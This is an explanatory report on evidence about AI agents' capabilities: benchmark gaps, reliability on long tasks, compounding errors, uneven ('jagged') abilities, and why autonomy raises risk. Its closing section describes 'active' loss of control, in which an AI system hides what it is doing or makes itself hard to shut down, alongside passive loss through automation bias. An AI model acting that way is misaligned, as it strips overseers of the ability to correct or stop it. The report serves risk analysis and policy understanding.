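At the time of the First Key Update, the best systems solved over 60% of SWE-bench Verified, more than 20 percentage points above the best score in any of the three workplace and web studies. The best agents scored about as high on GAIA as on SWE-bench Verified. Outside programming, agents in 2025 did well when a question had one short answer they could find by reading, and badly when they had to carry out a task through several applications or interpret what a user wanted.

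Part of the difference comes from how researchers report scores. Developers run each new model on SWE-bench Verified, so the best score on that benchmark is usually recent, whereas a published study includes only the models it tested. The gap between 60% and 30% may include several months of progress. The tasks also differ in difficulty, but the size of that difference can't be determined without human scores.

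Training probably explains more of the gap, because the method behind much of the recent progress works best where software can check the answer. Software can check answers to GAIA questions as well as code, but it is much harder to write a program that judges whether an email to an unhappy customer was tactful or whether a holiday plan suits a family.

If this explanation is right, form-filling, purchases and data entry should catch up with coding faster than work that depends on taste or on knowing the client. A developer can, for example, build a copy of an online shop, let an agent practise there thousands of times and check the database after each order. Lack of effort is a less likely cause of the gap, since companies had concentrated on computer use as well as coding.

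The studies do not show how much of the difficulty comes from using the screen. Researchers could test this by having an agent order the paper twice, once by clicking through the shop's pages and once by sending text commands directly to the shop's ordering system. If the agent succeeded only with the text commands, the problem would be in reading the screen and clicking accurately, which better vision or better software connections might fix. If it ordered the wrong paper both times, the problem would be in how it understood the request.

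The office and web scores are probably out of date. METR found in 2025 that agents' visual computer use was improving about as fast as their software work, and since then the coding tasks agents can complete have grown from about two hours to about a working week. If computer use kept pace, the 12%, 30% and 40% are far below what agents could do in late 2026. The scores are still evidence that, in 2025, a high score on a coding benchmark was a poor guide to how well an agent could do other office work.

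## Reliability on long tasks

A company can hand work to an agent only if it can count on the result. The reports use "reliability" for several properties that need different evidence: completing a task at least once in several attempts, completing it on every attempt, and getting through a long chain of steps without a mistake that ruins the result.

### Once or every time

Suppose an agent completes a task on 70% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. If a programmer runs the agent four times and keeps a version that passes the tests, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99%. But if a company has the agent send four invoices, the chance that all four are right is only 0.7⁴, or 24%.

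An agent can also average 70% by always completing seven tasks in ten and never completing the other three. Repeated attempts then make no difference, and the user only has to learn which tasks to give the agent.

In METR's tests, agents behave more like this consistent agent than like one that fails at random. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's observation that all of an agent's repeated runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. It also cites an estimate that requiring an agent to succeed in four runs out of four makes its 50% time horizon 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

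That drop is small because an agent's failures cluster on particular tasks. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard for the agent, it would need an 84% success rate per run to have an even chance of succeeding in all four runs. METR's typical curve reaches 84% at about a seventh of the 50% horizon, so the horizon would be about seven times shorter.

However, METR's runs repeat the same task in the same environment, while real requests vary. The 2026 Report notes that AI systems produce inconsistent outputs even from identical or similar inputs. An agent that passes a test eight times out of eight may still fail when a customer words the request differently.

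### The reports' conclusions on long tasks

The Interim Report described agents as unreliable, particularly at tasks with many steps. The 2025 Report said that agents "still struggle with work that requires many steps" and that most experts agreed AI could not independently carry out long projects, such as several days of programming or research. It left open whether developers could overcome this weakness by training models with more computing power and data.

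The 2026 Report has the firmest wording. "For now, reliable automation of long or complex tasks remains infeasible," Bengio and colleagues write. They explain that agents often lose track of their progress as tasks get longer, cannot reliably handle unexpected inputs, and can fail a whole project because of a simple error. They still list multi-day projects among the things AI cannot do independently.

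These conclusions are similar, although agents improved greatly between May 2024 and February 2026. An agent that fails at two-hour tasks and one that fails only at two-week tasks can both be described as struggling with long work. Of these conclusions, the one about multi-day projects is the most useful because it gives a length, so later evidence can contradict it. The 2026 Report's figures of 50% success on tasks of just over two hours and 80% on tasks of 25 minutes are more useful still, but they are averages over many tasks and don't measure how consistently an agent does any one of them.

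### How errors compound

The simplest explanation for failures on long tasks is that each step is another chance to make an error. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, and one wrong step ruins the result, its chance of completing 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%.

| Number of steps | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
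| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | Almost 0% | 0.7% | 61% |

An agent that scores 95% on short tasks can therefore still be almost certain to fail at long ones. The same arithmetic means that modest gains in accuracy per step can greatly extend an agent's time horizon. When accuracy per step rises from 95% to 99%, the number of steps that an agent has an even chance of completing rises from about 13 to about 69.

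The calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard, that every step must succeed, that a mistake on one step does not affect the others, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real tasks break all of these assumptions to some extent, so the calculation is best treated as a baseline.

### Testing a constant failure rate

Most tasks do not divide neatly into equal steps, so in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford measured their length by the time a person would need. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. An agent with a 50% horizon of h then completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/h).

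On this model, the 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is why an agent that can do one day's work cannot simply do it twice.

The model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, since setting 0.5^(t/h) to 0.8 gives t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322h. Ord compared this with the first published results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. He considered the ratio of about 0.25 close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

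Later results fit less well. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 for its fitted curves, which gives a ratio of about 0.2. That ratio is consistent with the four- to six-fold gap that Kwa and colleagues measured.

The two curves differ most on long tasks. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, they predict these success rates:

| Task length for a person | Constant failure rate | METR's typical curve |
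|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 23% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 14% |

If METR's curve is right, agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies, but succeed far more often on very long ones. An agent that still fails a quarter of 15-minute tasks can therefore be expected to complete some day-long tasks.

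Ord had also noticed that people did not fit his model. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. However, Ord pointed out that the human results combine people of different abilities, which alone could produce the slower decline.

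### Whether the failure rate falls during a task

Ord withdrew the constant-rate model on 4 February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He relied on a new analysis of METR's data that used the Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), where S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t and s sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1.

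Every model in the analysis had a k below 1. Most values were near 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people, and k changed little as models improved. Ord concluded that the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. He also concluded that newer models had longer horizons because their failure rates were lower throughout the task, not because those rates fell faster.

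His conclusion about what happens within a task does not follow from the data. If half of all tasks carry a constant 1% chance of failure per minute and the other half a constant 10% chance, the agent fails on 37% of the tasks in the first ten minutes, 25% of the remaining tasks in the next ten, and 17% of those still remaining in the ten after that. The average failure rate falls because the agent fails on most of the hard tasks early, even though the rate for each task stays the same. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 analysis.

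Zhao proved that many different patterns of failure within a task, including a rising failure rate, can produce exactly the same horizon curve, so even perfect measurement of the curve could not rule them out. A falling failure rate describes well how success declines across METR's tasks, but it is not evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task.

Repeated runs can help, because they show how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks. Zhao used METR's repeated runs this way and found no evidence of a falling rate. For several leading models, including all five in METR's older data, the rate seemed to rise. This result depends on several assumptions, including that the first hour of an eight-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. If long tasks are harder from the start, the rate can appear to rise even when it is constant within each task.

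The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour has a 99% horizon of 52 seconds if its failure rate is constant, but 18 seconds under METR's typical curve. In the comparison that Ord cites, the Weibull curve gave a 99% horizon 20 times shorter than METR's, although the two curves fitted the data about equally well. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and Kwa and colleagues had already warned that they could not measure even 95% horizons with confidence.

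More data of the same kind would help only slowly. An agent with a 99% success rate fails once in a hundred runs, so a few broken tests could double its apparent failure rate. Companies that need 99% reliability will learn more from testing an agent many times on their own tasks than from extending a curve fitted to METR's tasks.

### Two studies of how errors grow

The 2025 Report states that in two studies of mathematical reasoning, error rates rose faster with the number of reasoning steps than they would if errors compounded at a constant rate per step.

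*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) links pairs of school maths problems so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. In one pair, the model first works out how many female unicorns live in Scotland, given that there are 27 unicorns in the world, a third of them live in Scotland and two thirds of those are female. The answer, six, is the size of Peter's locker in cubic inches in the second problem. The model then has to find the size of Timothy's locker, given that Peter's is a quarter as big as Zack's and Zack's is half as big as Timothy's. The answer is 48 cubic inches.

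The researchers made 1,200 such pairs and also tested the models on the individual problems. A model that solves 90% of the first problems and 90% of the second ones should solve about 81% of the pairs (0.9 × 0.9). Most models did worse than this calculation predicted. The shortfall was two to 12 times as large for cheaper models as for more expensive models from the same developers, even when their scores on single problems were similar. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model built for mathematics, scored above 80% on a set of competition problems but solved less than 60% of the linked school problems.

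Hosseini and colleagues then looked for the cause. Accuracy fell when the second problem depended on the first one's answer, even if the model had worked out that answer correctly, but placing another problem before the second one had little effect. Some models also did worse on the first problem when a second one followed it, often because they overlooked a detail such as "each" or "per month". Leaked test questions were an unlikely cause, since most models did about equally well on the original problems and on versions with changed numbers.

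The other study, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), also used school maths problems. The 2025 Report says that adding irrelevant sentences lowered the accuracy of a preview version of o1 by 17.5%, which suggests that extra text alone can make a problem harder. The Report gives no figures from this study on how errors grow.

The linked problems are good evidence that models can do worse on a step when it depends on an earlier one. They are weaker evidence about long tasks, because each chain has only two problems, the models had no tools to check their work, and most of the models came out before reasoning systems became common. The 2025 Report's sentence could easily lead readers to think researchers had measured error growth over much longer chains.

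Two studies from 2026 extend this evidence to newer models. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers divided maths problems into milestones and gave models increasing amounts of help. In 33–48% of the groups of problems, depending on the model, it solved the milestones separately but could not combine them to solve the whole problem, even when given a list of the milestones and their answers.

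Zhao tested longer chains of arithmetic, in which a model started with a number and, at each step, multiplied it by one listed value and added another. The 24-step version of each task was identical to the first half of the 48-step version, so any difference on those steps had to come from the additional steps. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 such tasks eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the 24-step version, but in 573 of 800 runs of the 48-step version.

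Simple compounding cannot explain this drop from 87% to 72%, because both figures cover the same number of steps. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). A second model, gpt-oss-20b, dropped by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 to 96 steps, and about half of that drop came from the longer lists.

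Both models are small, and the chains of sums involved no tools or changing environment, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about leading agents. But the opening steps of a long task were harder than the same steps in a short one, which undermines the assumption behind Zhao's own analysis of METR's data. Zhao suggests that benchmark designers record whether each run is still correct at fixed points. Unlike a final score, these records would show where agents go wrong.

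### What can stop errors from compounding

Agents have several ways to keep a mistake from ruining a task. In the 20-step example, an agent with 95% accuracy per step finishes 36% of the time. If it notices and repairs four out of five mistakes, its effective error rate falls from 5% to 1% per step and it finishes 82% of the time, even though its first attempt at each step is no more accurate.

Retries also help, especially when an agent can test each step. An agent that can test only the final result, and starts over after a failure, has a 74% chance of succeeding within three attempts. If it can test each step and retry a failed one once, its chance is 95%, and it needs one extra step on average. This is one reason programming, where agents can run tests after each change, suits them better than most office work.

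These figures are upper estimates, because checks miss some failures and an agent that fails once is likely to fail again. A faulty check can also prompt the agent to change a step that was right.

Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read the records of 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 agent and 32 by a newer model. The GPT-4 agent tended to repeat actions that had not worked, while the newer model was much more likely to change its approach. Agents still struggled when the environment gave them no clear feedback or when they had to look for relevant information unprompted.

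Memory matters because the record of a long task eventually contains old plans, failed attempts and outdated results. A scaffold can keep a short list of what the agent has finished and checked, so the model does not have to work this out from the full record. The 2026 Report describes long-term memory as an emerging area of development.

Zhao's experiment gives some support to this approach. When the researchers gave the model the correct value after step 24 and had it do the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. The fresh start removed both the first half of the lists and the model's earlier reasoning, so the experiment does not show which of them had raised the error rate. An agent would also have to rely on its own saved result, and if that result was wrong, it would carry the mistake forward with less chance of finding it.

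### Multi-stage cyber operations

The 2026 Report's most detailed example of failure on long tasks is in its section on cyberattacks. The section describes agents that could not carry out multi-stage operations on their own because they took irrelevant actions, lost track of the operation's state and failed to recover from simple errors.

All three failures make the compounding of errors worse. An irrelevant action uses time and creates another opportunity for a mistake. An agent that has lost track of the situation chooses its next action based on false information, so one error makes the next more likely. Without recovery, even a minor error can end the operation. The example supports the report's general conclusion better than a low benchmark score would, because it shows what went wrong.

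An agent's failure to finish a long task alone is much weaker evidence about what people can do with its help. Someone who checks the agent's progress can correct a mistake, remind it of the current state and let it continue, which in effect divides one long task into several short ones. An agent that can't complete a whole cyber operation may still help with parts of it, and the same edition reports that criminals and state-associated groups were already using AI tools to assist in such operations.

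A company can often use an agent that is reliable for only an hour to complete a long project if an employee reviews its work every hour. Whether the agent is worth using depends on the cost of those reviews, which falls as the agent becomes able to work longer between them.

### Long tasks in 2026

Both full editions said that AI could not independently carry out projects of several days. For software tasks with clear goals, that is now out of date. In February 2026, the leading 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an agent completes half the time, was already about 12 hours. By METR's update of 20 November, leading agents could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

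The claim that agents cannot *reliably* automate long tasks has held up better. If the 50% horizon is a 40-hour working week and the 80% horizon is a fifth of that, agents succeed four times out of five on tasks of about eight hours. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in February, was closer to a tenth, which would give about four hours. Either figure is much longer than the 25 minutes in the 2026 Report, but an agent that fails one day-long task in five still needs someone to check its work.

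Estimates for 99% reliability are far less certain. With the same 40-hour horizon, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes, METR's typical curve gives about 12 minutes, and one Weibull curve gives well under a minute. The evidence from 2026 shows that agents can complete week-long software tasks, but it doesn't establish whether they can complete even a ten-minute task 99 times out of 100.

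## Uneven capabilities

Agents also differ from people in which tasks they fail. A system may solve a graduate-level physics problem and then miscount the chairs in a photograph. The 2026 Report calls this pattern "jagged", meaning that leading systems excel at some difficult tasks but fail at others that seem simpler. A good result on one task is therefore limited evidence of how a system will do on another, which affects how to interpret almost every score in the series.

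### Jagged or unreliable

Suppose three agents attempt the same four tasks many times, with these made-up success rates:

| Task, easiest for people first | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the chairs in a photo | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Summarise a short report | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Plan a trip to two cities | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Solve a graduate-level physics problem | 0% | 100% | 50% |

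All three agents average 50%. Agent A completes the tasks people find easy and fails the ones they find hard. Agent B is jagged but consistent, since it always miscounts the chairs and always solves the physics problem. Agent C has no strong or weak subjects, but it is unreliable because nobody can tell whether its next attempt will work.

Agent B's profile is jagged because its failures don't follow the order of difficulty that people would expect. Unequal success rates alone don't make a profile jagged, since Agent A's are just as unequal.

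Retrying often helps with Agent C but not with Agent B, so Agent B's user has to learn which tasks to give it. Uneven capabilities make this harder, because a person's sense of which tasks are easy is a poor guide to which ones the agent can do.

Bengio and colleagues do not always distinguish unevenness from unreliability. Soon after introducing the word "jagged" in their section on capabilities, they mention that systems sometimes generate false information and give inconsistent outputs for identical inputs. Both are problems of reliability, and a system could have them to the same degree on every task without being jagged.

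### The consulting experiment

The word "jagged" comes from an experiment with management consultants, described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023). The researchers worked with Boston Consulting Group and recruited 758 of its consultants, about 7% of those in non-managerial roles. Each consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts.

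Of the consultants, 385 developed ideas for new products in a series of 18 tasks. The other 373 had to solve a business problem using figures and interviews. The researchers chose this problem because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities.

On the 18 product tasks, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that was more than 40% higher in quality. Consultants who had scored below average at the start gained the most. On the business problem, those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer.

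The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, published by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) in *Organization Science*, gives the last result as 19% rather than 19 percentage points. If 80% of consultants solved the problem without AI, a fall of 19 percentage points would leave 61%, while a fall of 19% would leave about 65%. On either reading, the consultants did worse on this problem with AI, even though it helped them with another part of their job.

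The experiment measured people using a chatbot, so it is indirect evidence about what AI can do alone. A plainly bad answer would have done little harm, because the consultants could have ignored it. The published version reports that they tended to rely on AI too much, and that the limits of its ability were not obvious to them even on familiar work. The result also rests on a single task that the researchers picked for its difficulty, so it shows that such tasks exist in a consultant's job but not how common they are.

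The 2026 Report says that AI does the harder task and fails the easier one. Dell'Acqua and colleagues made the more modest claim that AI may be able to do only one of two tasks that seem equally hard to people. The published version of their paper defines jaggedness as "systematic differences" from what human abilities would lead people to expect. Their consulting experiment did not test the Report's stronger claim, so the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

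### Simple failures in the reports

The Interim Report and the 2025 Report described AI's performance as "uneven", which can mean merely that a system is better at some things than at others, as every person is. The preferred word in the 2026 Report was "jagged", which appears in the key developments, the executive summary and the section on current capabilities.

The 2025 Report gives the clearest figure, mentioned in the previous section. The accuracy of a preview version of o1 fell by up to 17.5% when school maths problems contained irrelevant sentences. In a made-up example, Mia picks 40 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and five of Tuesday's apples are smaller than the rest. How many apples does she have? The answer is 70, but a system that uses every number in the problem may subtract the five and answer 65.

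This weakness is odd for a model whose full version outranked most human competitors in programming contests, but it is limited. If the preview version solved 95% of the original problems, it would still have solved about 78% of the altered ones. Some pupils would also subtract the five apples, so a fair comparison with people would require testing them on the same altered problems.

The 2026 Report has more examples, with varying support:

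| Failure | Evidence cited in the 2026 Report |
|---|---|
| Miscounting the objects in a scene | Two studies, no figures |
| Maths problems with irrelevant information | One study by an AI company, no figures |
| A pop-up advertisement that derails a whole task | One study, of deliberate attacks |
| Questions about everyday Ethiopian culture | One study, 12% correct, against 79% for US culture |
| Languages with non-Latin scripts or little digital text | One evaluation across 83 languages, no figures |

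AI systems' failures at counting objects are the best example of their uneven capabilities, because almost any adult can count. Yet leading models scored over 80% on a test of graduate-level science and solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Bengio and colleagues give no scores for counting, so a reader can't tell whether the systems failed with three objects or only with thirty.

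How strange the Ethiopian example seems depends on whom the models are compared with. The questions are easy for someone who lives in Ethiopia, but most Americans would probably do badly on them, and most Ethiopians would get some of the American questions wrong. The models' profile is not especially strange compared with a typical American's. Their weakness on the Ethiopian questions is still a serious fault in a product for worldwide use, and a developer testing only in the United States would miss it.

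In these examples, some systems failed at tasks that most people find easy. The examples are not a random sample of the work people do, so they don't show how many such tasks there are. The models were also tested before December 2025, and some of the failures may since have disappeared.

### What a high score allows one to infer

An examiner who sets an engineering student ten problems in mechanics does not also check that she can count, read a plan or ignore a useless number. People who can do the hard things have nearly always learned the easy ones on the way. The case against doing the same with AI runs as follows:

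1. A high score supports conclusions about untested tasks only if the skills involved tend to come together.
2. In people they do, and tests designed for people depend on it.
3. In AI systems they do not come together in the same way.
4. So a high score does not, by itself, show that an AI system can do neighbouring tasks.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second has exceptions, such as a brilliant mathematician who gets lost on the way home, but for basic skills it is reliable enough that employers depend on it when they read a degree certificate. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and the simple failures above are the evidence for it.

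In his note on o3, Bengio treated the model's ability at more open-ended tasks as unknown despite its high scores. The 2026 Report says that uneven capabilities make AI hard to assess with a single metric. This also applies to the report's own headline figure, the time horizon, which is a single number.

One objection to the third premise is that AI systems' scores tend to rise together. For example, o3 improved in mathematics, abstract reasoning and software engineering. If these skills were unrelated in AI systems, such broad improvement in one model would be a remarkable coincidence. A critic could conclude that AI systems have something like general ability, and that a high score on one test is good evidence of how a system will do on others.

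Suppose that three successive models score 40%, 60% and 80% on a coding test, and 10%, 20% and 30% on a test of booking travel. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, because each rise of 20 points in coding comes with a rise of 10 points in booking. From this pattern, we could predict that a model scoring 90% in coding would score about 35% in booking. Yet the third model still fails 70% of the bookings, and the gap between coding and booking scores grows from 30 points for the first model to 50 for the third.

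A strong correlation therefore suggests that a model that beats its predecessor at coding will probably beat it at booking travel too, but not that a model that is good at coding is good at booking travel. Predicting one score from the other requires results from earlier models on both tasks, and for most of the work people do, nobody has collected them.

The correlations also come from which tests researchers choose to run. Developers want good results on well-known benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, and they can train for all of them at once. High correlations among those benchmarks are little evidence of how well a model will do on tasks that few people think to test, such as counting chairs.

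A high score on one task is some evidence about how a system will perform on similar tasks, since models that are better at one task tend to be better at others. But it is weak evidence that the system has reached a useful level on any of those tasks, which is usually what an employer or a regulator wants to know.

A second objection is that the gaps close with each new model. Some do, as o3's result in abstract reasoning showed. But a gap can close because models have improved in general or because developers have trained them on that kind of problem, and only general improvement is a reason to expect related gaps to close too.

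It is also hard to judge from lists of failures whether AI is becoming less jagged. Each new list includes only what AI still gets wrong at the time, so AI will look jagged in every edition however quickly the old gaps close. It would be fairer to test every new model on the same list, such as the one in the 2026 Report.

### Research tasks in 2026

Newer evidence of unevenness comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, which measures how the company's coding agents speed up its AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without human intervention in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. The estimate was 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

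*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents the second figure as a 75% failure rate. That probably overstates the problem, because some of the tasks counted as failures may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in. For a company deciding how many engineers it needs, an agent that finishes with one correction is much more useful than one that produces nothing.

A difference of 54 percentage points is large, but it shows a jagged profile only if people find the two kinds of work about equally hard. Watching a training run for signs of trouble may well be easier for people too. In that case, the agents are doing better at easier work, as Agent A does in the first table.

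OpenAI's other estimates sort tasks by the time a person would need:

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates follow the order of difficulty for humans, with less success on longer tasks. Whether the gap seems to be closing depends on the measure. It barely changed in percentage points, from 10 to 11, but the success rate grew 2.7-fold on longer tasks while it doubled on shorter ones.

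OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the rise in the success rate does not measure capability gains alone. Such a change could have lowered the rate, if researchers came to trust agents with harder work, or raised it, if they learned which tasks agents do badly and kept those for themselves.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) divide AI's strengths and weaknesses differently. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. All three contributed to the 2026 Report, Kapoor and Bommasani as members of the writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser.

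Their main evidence is an experiment from August. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model, further computing power for experiments and full access to the web. It could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished. Each paper's original authors then graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

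The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the human researchers, then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They also had other AI tools review their drafts over dozens of rounds, and none of those reviews recommended acceptance. Many of the criticisms matched those the human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings.

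Only part of this is jaggedness in the strict sense. Deciding when a research question has a good enough answer is hard for people too, and a new doctoral student might also do the engineering and then misjudge the result. The agents' failures at easy things are clearer evidence of it. Both exceeded a strict limit on paper length. They also stopped with hours left and more than half of the model budget unspent, although they could check their spending at any time and had concluded in their own reviews that the papers were not good enough.

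Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's own scaffold. Nearly all the same failures appeared, so they probably do not come from one badly designed scaffold. But two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written what they were grading. In their essay on the experiment, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate and that this could influence their research. Their co-authors disagreed about the cause of the failures. Some saw a lack of creativity, and others saw an inability to let go of early conclusions.

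*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that agents often failed where real research differs from benchmark conditions. It also describes a test in which reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel but less feasible than those of human researchers. When experts carried out the ideas, the AI's advantage disappeared and reviewers gave higher ratings to the projects based on human ideas.

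The evidence that a chasm exists is stronger than the evidence that it is growing. To show growth, researchers would need to run the same open-ended test on older and newer models, and the August experiment covers only one point in time. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it regularly with better models. Until they do, the claim that the chasm is growing is based on rapid progress on verifiable tasks and an impression that open-ended work has not kept up.

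If the gap lasts, it will limit how much agents can speed up a project that needs both kinds of work. Kapoor and Narayanan refer to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which implies that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and half of the work is easy to check. If agents do that half 100 times faster, the project still takes 50.5 days. Even if 90% of the work is easy to check, the project takes 10.9 days, which is about nine times faster.

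### Possible causes

**Training data** is best supported as an explanation for differences in performance between languages and cultures. Bengio and colleagues note that most of it comes from Western sources, and the evaluation across 83 languages found substantially lower performance in languages with few digital resources. This is a correlation, but it covers many languages and the mechanism is simple, since a model can hardly learn what its training data leaves out. A shortage of data is a less convincing explanation for miscounting, because the internet has many pictures of countable objects.

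Another proposed cause is the training method already discussed, which works best on problems with checkable answers. This fits agents' greater success in coding than in office work. Kapoor and Narayanan add that AI systems have quickly become faster and more efficient, which is easy to measure. But these tasks differ in many other ways that could also explain the pattern. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without this method and compare the resulting capabilities across tasks.

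OpenAI's two figures don't fit this explanation well. The agents did far better at monitoring training runs than on the serving code, even though engineers can test serving code for correct outputs and speed, while deciding whether a training run has gone wrong seems to need more judgement. The serving code may have been harder, or its tests may have missed what mattered to the researchers, but agents evidently don't always do well on tasks that software can check.

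Poor perception would naturally explain errors in counting and spatial reasoning, since a model that misreads an image will give a wrong answer however well it reasons afterwards. The studies in the 2026 Report found these failures in tasks that involve images. That is consistent with poor perception but does not prove it, because the model might identify every object and still miscount. Giving the model the same scene as a written list of objects would help to separate perception errors from reasoning errors.

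None of the three explanations easily accounts for the effect of irrelevant sentences. Training data contains plenty of school maths, software can check the answers, and there is no image to misread. Perhaps ordinary maths problems rarely include a number that the solver should ignore, so models learn to use every number. If so, the type of training data would matter more than the amount. Developers could test this by adding problems with useless numbers to the training set and checking whether models also learn to ignore other kinds of distraction.

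## Why the reports link autonomy to risk

A chatbot's occasional mistakes do little harm if a person reads each answer before using it. An agent acts on its own answers, so the same mistake can lead it to send an email, delete a file or make a payment. All three long editions argue that autonomy raises risk for this reason. The argument is sound, but how much risk autonomy adds depends on how many mistakes people would have caught, how well other safeguards replace human review, and what the agent has access to.

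### The argument from reduced oversight

Bengio put the argument most plainly in the Interim Report. Developers build agents to reduce the need for human involvement, which also reduces oversight. Less oversight makes accidents more likely and lets people with harmful aims automate more of their work. He also linked agents to loss of control, future scenarios in which society can no longer constrain some advanced agents even when they are clearly causing harm.

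The 2025 Report uses programming as an example. Someone who runs and debugs a chatbot's code may notice a fault before it reaches the larger program, whereas an agent can run and debug the code itself. The report warns in the same passage that agents allow "more widespread applications with less human oversight". In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues write that agents' failures can do more harm "because humans have fewer chances to intervene".

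The argument assumes that agents won't become accurate enough to make up for the loss of human review. In a hypothetical company, a chatbot drafts 1,000 customer emails a month. Serious errors appear in 5% of the drafts, and an employee who reads every draft catches four out of five of the bad ones, so ten bad emails go out. An agent with the same error rate and no reviewer would send 50. To send only ten, it would need an error rate of 1%. If the agent's low cost led the company to send 10,000 emails a month, the rate would have to fall to 0.1%.

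The argument holds the error rate and the number of tasks constant, so it doesn't imply that every agent is riskier than every chatbot. In practice, both change. According to the 2026 Report, AI systems had generally become more reliable since January 2025, and companies were deploying them far more as a result. Fewer errors per task reduce the total harm, while more tasks increase it, and the report doesn't estimate which effect was larger.

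### Whether agents really reduce human involvement

An agent can work under close supervision, and some coding agents ask the user to approve every command, but the time this takes discourages it. If an agent takes 200 actions in an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one, checking them all takes 100 minutes. A company that required this would lose much of the benefit of using the agent.

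The 2025 Report describes two other pressures. Companies and governments may hand over more decisions than they would like because they fear falling behind competitors. People also tend to stop checking a system they have come to trust. Research on this tendency, called automation bias, has documented many cases of people complacently following automated systems' recommendations.

If these pressures go far enough, they lead to what the 2025 Report calls "passive" loss of control. People leave important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, even though the systems do not resist human control. In "active" loss of control, a system behaves in ways that undermine control, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down.

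The argument from reduced oversight leads most directly to passive loss of control, which requires the fewest assumptions about what AI might do. Researchers have studied this kind least, as the 2025 Report acknowledges, so policymakers have the least evidence about it. The 2026 Report limits its chapter on loss of control to the active kind and partly covers scenarios similar to the passive kind in a chapter on human autonomy.

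Automation bias also weakens the claim that people catch errors. If the employee in the email example catches only one error in ten, 45 of the 50 bad emails still go out. Removing the employee would let through only five more, so a company that keeps a person in the process for appearance's sake gains little safety.

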